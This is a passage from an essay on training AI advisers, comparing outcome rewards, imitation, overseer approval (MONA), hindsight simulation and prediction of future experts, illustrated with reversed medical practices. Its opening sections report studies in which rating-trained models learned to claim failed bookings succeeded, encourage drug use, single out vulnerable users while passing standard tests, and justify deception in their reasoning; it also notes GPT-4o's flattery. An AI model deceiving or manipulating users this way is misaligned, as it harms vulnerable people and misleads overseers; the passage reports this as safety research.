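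Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behavior. In one setting, users asked it to book a ticket, but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the model learned to provide it. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks.

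Because few real people are likely to reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users giving such ratings. The model learned to identify those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. At first the descriptions contained hints that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent, but the model also targeted them when the descriptions contained no such hints. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, presumably because test questions seldom resemble those users' conversations.

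These experiments rewarded the model over only one or two exchanges, so myopic training would not have prevented most of the harm. A lie about a booking, for example, earns a reward immediately. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase much. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the slow manipulation that myopic training is supposed to prevent.

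Two attempted remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting. Having a stronger model remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced the harm in several settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying but began to discourage people from traveling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

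The users were simulated, and the researchers concede that one setting was unrealistic because harmful choices always turned out pleasantly. The experiments show what a model would learn from such ratings, but not how many real people give them. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, since the model normally knows nothing about the individual rater and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But Williams and colleagues cite a study in which models learned to convince human raters that wrong answers were correct.

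In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of release because it flattered users excessively. The company later said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and that it believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. *Who's in Charge?* found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly, which suggests that the incentive exists well beyond that one update.

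### Outcomes an adviser can hardly sway

An outcome is safer to reward if the adviser can't improve the record without improving the person's life. Few outcomes meet this standard completely, but they differ a great deal:

| Outcome | How an adviser could improve it without helping |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction or self-reported wellbeing | Flatter the client, or lower what the client hopes for |
| Continued use of the service | Make the client dependent |
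| Symptoms scored by an interviewer who doesn't know the treatment | Change what the client tells the interviewer |
| Blood pressure or a laboratory test | Recommend a drug that changes only the measurement |
| A school exam marked by outsiders | Drill the pupil in that exam's questions |
| Deaths in the hospital | Send dying patients home |
| Deaths anywhere, from official records | Very little, if the count includes everyone it advised |

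The larger test of the AI Clinician counted only deaths in the hospital, because its records ended at discharge, and the vasopressin study also counted only hospital deaths. VASSPR uses state and federal death records as well as hospital ones, and it assigns each patient to a group when they are first treated for septic shock. A hospital therefore can't improve its figures by discharging people early or dropping difficult cases. VASSPR's staff also review records without knowing which rule applied, which matters little for deaths but more for side effects, where they have to use judgment.

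An adviser that learns from results needs controlled comparisons and outcomes that are hard to manipulate. Survival was hard to manipulate in the AI Clinician's data, but the estimate was still unreliable because doctors had treated sicker patients differently. Randomization can remove that bias, but it doesn't make an outcome harder to manipulate. If a company randomly assigned users to a flattering chatbot or a blunt one, the trial might correctly find that flattery raised satisfaction, and training on that result would produce more flattery.

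Rewarding an adviser based on death records and exam results removes its incentive to distort the client's report, but training can still reward manipulation as a means to a real benefit. An adviser rewarded for survival could gain by exaggerating the danger of refusing an operation, and it would have years to learn what frightens each patient. Williams and colleagues saw a hint of this when they let their trained models reason before replying. The written reasoning often justified deceiving a vulnerable user as being for the user's own good, although such reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

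These outcomes also leave out much of what people want from an adviser. Death records don't show whether a grieving client feels less alone, and an adviser rewarded only for survival would have no reason to spare a patient a painful treatment that adds a week of life. Developers, or outside researchers running trials, can still ask clients how they feel without using the answers as a reward. If the answers never affect its training, the adviser isn't rewarded for swaying them. But a company that builds many versions and keeps the one whose clients report doing best is again selecting for influence over those reports, though more slowly.

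## Whether anything short of outcome feedback could have corrected these errors

Training an adviser on how its own clients fare can expose errors that nobody in the profession has noticed, but this requires good comparisons and outcomes that the adviser can't easily manipulate. Developers could avoid those difficulties if some other signal corrected the same errors. The table compares five candidate signals across the practices from earlier sections. "Records" means results that someone collected without assigning treatments.

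| Practice | Reasoning about mechanism | Records | Practitioners' own observation | Approval | Research from outside the profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm drugs | Gave grounds for doubt, no verdict | Gave no sign of harm on this scale | Misled: monitors improved | About half of cardiologists approved | Reviews of older trials raised doubts |
| Hormones for the heart | Misled: cholesterol improved | Wrong until reanalyzed after the trial | Showed only relief of symptoms | Favored hormones | None with better evidence |
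| Front sleeping for babies | Misled: fear of choking | Right by 1970, if pooled | Misled: babies slept longer | Favored the front | Right, but nobody combined it |
| Stents to prevent heart attacks | Pointed both ways | Misled: treated patients did better | Misled: most patients improved | Favored stents | None with better evidence |
| Trauma debriefing | Cast doubt on the benefit only | No consistent benefit | Misled: most people recover | Misled: participants praised it | None with better evidence |
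| Counseling of boys | Favored counseling | Useful only because a coin had assigned the boys | Could not show the alternative | Misled: men credited their counselors | None with better evidence |
| Guessing words from context | Experiments refuted the theory of reading | Showed losses, but years later | Misled: early books made guessing easy | Favored guessing | Right, decades earlier |

Practitioners' observation and approval failed to correct the error in every row of the table. Sometimes people were improving anyway, as with chest pain or a recent trauma, and sometimes the harm was too rare for one parent or doctor to notice, as with infant deaths. Either way, nobody saw what would have happened without the practice. Reasoning about mechanism gave grounds for doubt in several cases, but it never showed by itself that a practice did more harm than good. Records indicated the right answer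 in advance only for sleeping position, where the effect was very large. Reading was the only case where a rival group of experts had a well-tested alternative.

The cases also differ in how much doubt should have been enough to change practice. Turning a baby onto its back has no downside, but giving up stents would have left some patients in pain, so that change required better evidence.

The table includes only practices that failed a good test, which makes the correctives look weaker than they are. If reasoning or observation led doctors to abandon a bad practice before anyone ran a trial, it never became a famous reversal. The table also leaves out false alarms, such as the reasoning about extra heartbeats that counted against beta blockers, even though beta blockers saved lives.

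### Does weak evidence predict a reversal?

An AI could check how good the evidence for a practice is and distrust whatever rests on opinion. Medical guidelines make this easy, because many print a grade for the evidence beside each recommendation. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) checked whether these grades predict which recommendations last. They took 619 of the strongest recommendations in favor of an action from 11 American cardiology guidelines and looked for each one in the next version. The committees had kept 495 of them (80%), weakened or reversed 57 and dropped 67 without comment. The guidelines had given a level of evidence for 448 of the recommendations, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014).

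| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept in the next version |
|---|---|
| Several randomized trials | 90.5% |
| One randomized trial, or observational data | 81.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

So weak evidence predicts withdrawal, but not strongly. An AI that rejected every recommendation based on opinion would have rejected advice that the experts went on to keep in nearly three cases out of four. Some of that advice was presumably wrong too, since an untested recommendation can survive for decades. Withdrawal doesn't prove a recommendation was wrong either, because a committee may drop advice that has become too obvious to include.

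The middle grade is less reassuring than it looks in the table. The share of recommendations kept ranged from 15% to 94% across guidelines. After adjusting for this variation, Neuman and colleagues found that the odds of being weakened, reversed or dropped were 3.5 times as high for recommendations based on one trial or on observational data as for those based on several trials. The odds were 3.1 times as high for recommendations based on expert opinion, so the two lower grades did about equally badly.

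Later work on Cochrane reviews found a similar pattern. Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, compared 150 reviews with updated versions that included more data. Where reviewers had rated the evidence as high certainty, 27 of 29 results (93%) kept the same direction and statistical significance. The figures for moderate, low and very low certainty were 76%, 65% and 75%, so results with the top rating were more stable than the rest, but stability did not follow the order of the lower three ratings.

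A conference abstract on 150 pairs of Cochrane analyses, *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects estimates?*, reports a steadier decline. The chance that an estimate stayed within 10% of its old value fell by about a fifth with each lower grade of evidence. The pattern was less clear with a 5% margin. The top grade did better with both margins, but the ranking of the lower grades seems to depend on the margin.

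If only recommendations with the highest level of evidence are safe, an AI that limited itself to them could make few recommendations. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines* covers 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Only 14% of their recommendations had the highest level of evidence, and 46% rested on expert opinion. The committees still put 49% of their recommendations in the strongest class. Even if that class included every recommendation with the highest level of evidence, 71% of the class would lack such evidence.

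Grading evidence also misses some errors. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* describes 11 recommendations that specialist societies later reversed, at least four of which had rested on randomized trials. In 2000, for example, the British society recommended the drug isosorbide mononitrate to prevent bleeding from swollen veins in patients who could have neither the usual drug, propranolol, nor a procedure to tie off the veins. It relied on two trials that found no significant difference between the two drugs. A later trial compared isosorbide mononitrate with a placebo and found that it did not reduce bleeding or deaths. An AI that accepted evidence because it came from randomized trials would have approved the recommendation, though one that read the two original trials closely might have objected that failing to find a difference is weak evidence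 that the drugs work equally well.

A grade also can't show which way an error runs, so it could not have revealed that the heart-rhythm drugs were deadly.

### Forecasting a trial before anyone runs it

A model that could predict what a trial would find could warn against a practice years before the trial. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested whether language models could predict the results of economics experiments, nearly all randomized. She gave the models the researchers' registered plans and asked for the size of each effect. The models had no web access, and the results came out after their training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast.

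For each forecast, the models also gave a range that was supposed to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so the width of the range is a useful guide to how far to trust a forecast.

These forecasts are good, but they provide little evidence about medical reversals. When Vivalt coded the outcomes so that positive effects were always desirable, few results or forecasts were negative. A model could therefore do well on this test while hardly ever predicting harm. Vivalt also notes that studies with detailed plans, like these, may be the easiest to forecast.

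Drug trials are closer to the subject. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected questions about trials whose results nobody had published by a given date, and searched the web, news and company reports to confirm this. GPT-5 predicted whether a treatment would do significantly better than its comparison with 71% accuracy on one set of trials and 74% on another, where guessing scores 50%. It scored 78% and 58% on whether a trial would reach its goal, and simple statistical models trained on the features of past trials beat the 58%. GPT-5 is an old model, and Vivalt found that more capable models tended to forecast better, so current ones would probably do better on drugs too.

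In preliminary tests, giving the models animal and observational studies made their predictions worse. Results from similar completed trials helped more, but the gains were modest and inconsistent. The best warnings about the heart-rhythm drugs had also come from earlier trials.

Neither study was designed to test practices that experts already trusted, and there are reasons to expect worse forecasts for those. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models will overrate a treatment's chances because journals prefer to publish successes, and proposes checking this on 200 to 500 completed trials. If that is right, models will tend to predict that a trusted treatment works even when a trial would show that it doesn't. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of forecasts in biology, chemistry and physics, found that models benefit from background knowledge selected by experts, and that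 the background they produce themselves is less useful. For a mistaken practice, the experts' background would include the mistaken theory.

A model's skill at imitating people doesn't show how accurate its forecasts are. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that some models and prompts reproduced people's survey answers about equally well but differed greatly in how accurately they estimated a treatment's effect on those answers. Choosing the prompts that gave the most realistic answers even made the estimates worse. The choice was based on answers from people who had received no treatment, so it could not reward accurate estimates of the effect. Training a model to imitate doctors doesn't reward accurate estimates of treatment effects either.

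Even a fairly good forecaster would raise many false alarms. Suppose one in five established practices would fail a trial, and a model correctly classifies 72% of both the failures and the successes. Out of 1,000 practices, it would flag 144 of the 200 that fail, but also 224 of the 800 that work, so only 39% of its warnings would be right. No doctor should stop a treatment on that basis, but a research agency that tested the flagged practices first would find failures about twice as often as one that chose practices at random.

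### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

The proof that *MONA*, the myopic method based on an overseer's approval, does at least as well as imitation is short. Let V_π(s) be the total reward to expect if an expert handles everything from situation *s* onward. Suppose the overseer scores each action by its immediate reward plus the value of handing over to the expert afterward:

Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_π(s′)]

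where s′ is the situation that follows. The trained program picks the action with the highest score. The expert's own choice is always among the options, so the program's choice is at least as good at each step, and it follows that

V_MONA(s) ≥ V_π(s)

in every situation. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as one step of improvement over the expert, where imitation gives none. The improvement could be valuable in medicine. A tired doctor may forget a drug that she would recognize as the right choice if somebody asked her, and a program trained on her considered judgment would remember it.

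The proof assumes true scores, but a real overseer doesn't know V_π and has to estimate it, so the program maximizes the overseer's estimate. Suppose that cardiologists give a drug to half of the patients who qualify for it. They believe it saves two lives per hundred patients treated, but it actually kills five. A program that imitates them treats about half of the qualifying patients and causes about 2.5 deaths per hundred who qualify. An overseer who shares the cardiologists' belief always scores prescribing above not prescribing, so a program trained on the overseer's approval treats every qualifying patient and causes five deaths per hundred. It does worse than the cardiologists because they didn't always act on their mistaken belief.

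Farquhar and colleagues tested imperfect approval by adding random errors to the scores in a simple game where a program pushes boxes into a hole under a camera. Even with large errors, they found a planning horizon at which the program did its task well without learning to block the camera. That is encouraging about careless overseers. But a shared belief in a drug raises the score of every prescription, unlike random errors, which vary in direction from one situation to the next.

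As a compromise, the program could learn from real results for a few steps and use approval for whatever comes later. This can backfire. In one small example from the paper, a program that considers only the next step happens to take the best path and scores 91, while one that considers the next two steps takes the other path and scores −91. Looking a little further ahead helps only if the medium-term result is a good predictor of the long-term one. It wasn't for Reading Recovery, where the children near the cutoff gained in first grade but were behind by third.

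The overseer could instead get better forecasts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen, or commissioning a team of researchers. They warn that a market might correctly predict a high reward without revealing that the program would earn it by cheating. Bettors in 1988 would also have relied on the same evidence about the drugs as cardiologists did.

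The method leaves room for correction because the overseer can base approval on almost anything, including entire research projects, except the observed consequences of the program's own actions. An overseer who reads a trial of a drug in other patients can stop approving the drug the next day.

### Judging advice after simulated consequences

Farquhar and colleagues also discuss reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025. To discourage sycophancy, an overseer judges an answer only after seeing a simulation of what happens when the person follows it. For example, a customer may be delighted to hear from an assistant that a camera has a feature it actually lacks, but an overseer who sees the simulated customer unpack the camera will be unhappy with that answer.

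This should work well for errors of that kind, because whoever builds the simulation knows what the camera can do, but the builder wouldn't know the real effects of a mistaken medical practice. A simulator based on the cardiology textbooks of 1988 would have shown the extra heartbeats disappearing and the patient in good health a year later, and the overseer would have approved the prescription with more confidence. A simulator based on patient records would have reproduced any confounding in them, as the table of probabilities behind the AI Clinician could.

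Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight for a different reason. The program can learn to exploit the simulation over several steps, as it did in their loan experiment when they used simulated outcomes as approval. They prefer to rely on foresight and deal with flattery by other means. The choice between hindsight and foresight hardly matters for a shared error, because both score the program by the overseer's theory of the drug.

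### Asking what later experts would say

Today's experts may be wrong about a practice, but experts in 2040 will know more, so perhaps an AI should imitate them instead. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops a similar idea. It treats a language model as a predictor of what an observer would see, given what the observer has seen so far. One could show the model a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation from a year later, or supply the title page of a guideline dated 2040 and ask for the text. This would keep the main advantage of imitation, because a model that only predicts gets no reward for influencing anyone.

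Hubinger and colleagues point out several difficulties. A model trained only on past text may not be able to predict future text, and might instead write today's guideline with a new date. It might also predict that an AI will have written the guideline, and copy that AI's faults. And the model predicts what an observer would see, which need not be the truth. If the profession keeps its error until 2040, an accurate prediction of its guidelines up to then will contain the error.

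Even a flawless predictor would face a further problem with a practice that nobody has tested. Suppose a trial will take place before 2040 and the committee will follow its result. Then

P(the 2040 guideline recommends the practice) = P(the trial finds a benefit)

and asking for the guideline is another way of asking for a forecast of the trial. If the model shares the confidence of today's doctors and puts the chance of success at 85%, then 85% of the guidelines it writes will recommend the practice. If it always gives the most likely text, all of them will.

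Predicting what later experts would conclude is more promising where those experts needed no new data. The two studies of infant sleeping position were in print by 1970, and a model asked to predict the conclusions of a careful review in 1990 might have combined them. Giving today's experts longer to reflect, or training a model to predict what they would then conclude, could help in the same way. A panel of cardiologists given a year to think in 1988 might at least have come to doubt the heart-rhythm drugs.

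But experts can't supply a missing comparison by reflecting. Without one, their best conclusion would be that they don't know whether the practice works and should run a trial, and experts who believe in the practice may not reach even that conclusion.

### Correcting the profession, then retraining the model

Outcome feedback can reach an AI in two ways. Developers can reward the model for how its clients fare, or people can run a trial, change what doctors do, and retrain an imitator on the new practice. In the second case the imitator learns the corrected practice, but it is still scored only on how closely it matches the doctors, so persuading a client to report feeling better doesn't change its score. Researchers and doctors also see the trial results first and can check whether the outcome was real and whether the groups were comparable.

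Professions already correct themselves through outcome feedback. Niven and colleagues found that 41% of articles about abandoning a medical practice named randomized trials as the evidence that should prompt it, more than named any other kind. Only 4% named studies that follow patients without assigning treatment, and 2% named expert consensus. In gastroenterology, ten of the 11 reversed recommendations came with new evidence, which included randomized trials in seven cases.

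The cost is delay, which has three parts:

total delay = time until a trial reports + time until practice changes + time until retraining

The first part is often the longest, and for the typical reversed cancer practice it lasted at least nine years. An AI that learned directly from outcomes would still have had to wait for patients to die or for pupils to reach third grade, but it could have saved the time that people took to become suspicious, find money and recruit. Doctors had been suppressing extra heartbeats since the 1970s, but the main trial of the practice took only about two years to show that two of the drugs were killing patients.

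The second part varies widely. Sales of flecainide fell sharply after the heart-rhythm trial, whereas most American teachers of young children still used cueing 19 years after the National Reading Panel reported in favor of phonics. In *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, four to 15 years passed between the guideline that made a recommendation and the one that reversed it, with a median of six. Some of that time went by before the new evidence existed, so the figure overstates how long the committees took to react. But doctors then have to follow the new guideline, which can take more time.

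Publishing the evidence alone seems to be a poor way to change practice. Niven and colleagues report that active efforts to change what doctors do were the most likely to succeed. They also cite estimates of the prevalence of low-value practices, which range from 16% to 46%. Only two of the 109 publications they reviewed dealt with keeping an abandoned practice from coming back.

A delay in correcting a common and deadly practice can kill many people. At the rate estimated for England and Wales, six more years of advice to lay babies on their fronts would have meant about 3,700 deaths.

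Developers can shorten the second part considerably. They don't have to wait for the average doctor to change, because they choose whom the model imitates. After a convincing trial, they can retrain it on doctors who have already changed their practice, or on the revised guideline, and the new advice then reaches every user at once. In the tests of superseded practice, current models had learned nearly all the long-settled reversals but fewer of the recent ones, so developers could still shorten this part further. Forecasts and evidence grades could help shorten the first part by suggesting which practices researchers should test first, though they are too unreliable to overturn a practice on their own.

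The arrangement can fail if doctors start taking the model's advice. Suppose a trial shows that a drug is useless, but the model still recommends it and busy doctors prescribe it. Their prescriptions become the next set of demonstrations, and the model relearns the old practice from decisions it influenced. To prevent this, developers would have to keep some demonstrations from doctors who work without the model, or discard demonstrations that conflict with the trial.

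Trials of the AI adviser itself also need care, because choosing among many versions by what their clients report would bring back the reward for influencing those reports. A trial that compares a finished adviser with ordinary treatment, and is used only to decide whether to adopt it, is no riskier in this respect than a drug trial. A company can avoid most of this risk by testing practices instead of versions of the adviser. For example, it could use human tutors and exams marked by outsiders to find out whether sounding out words works better than guessing them, and then train the model to imitate the tutors who used the better method.
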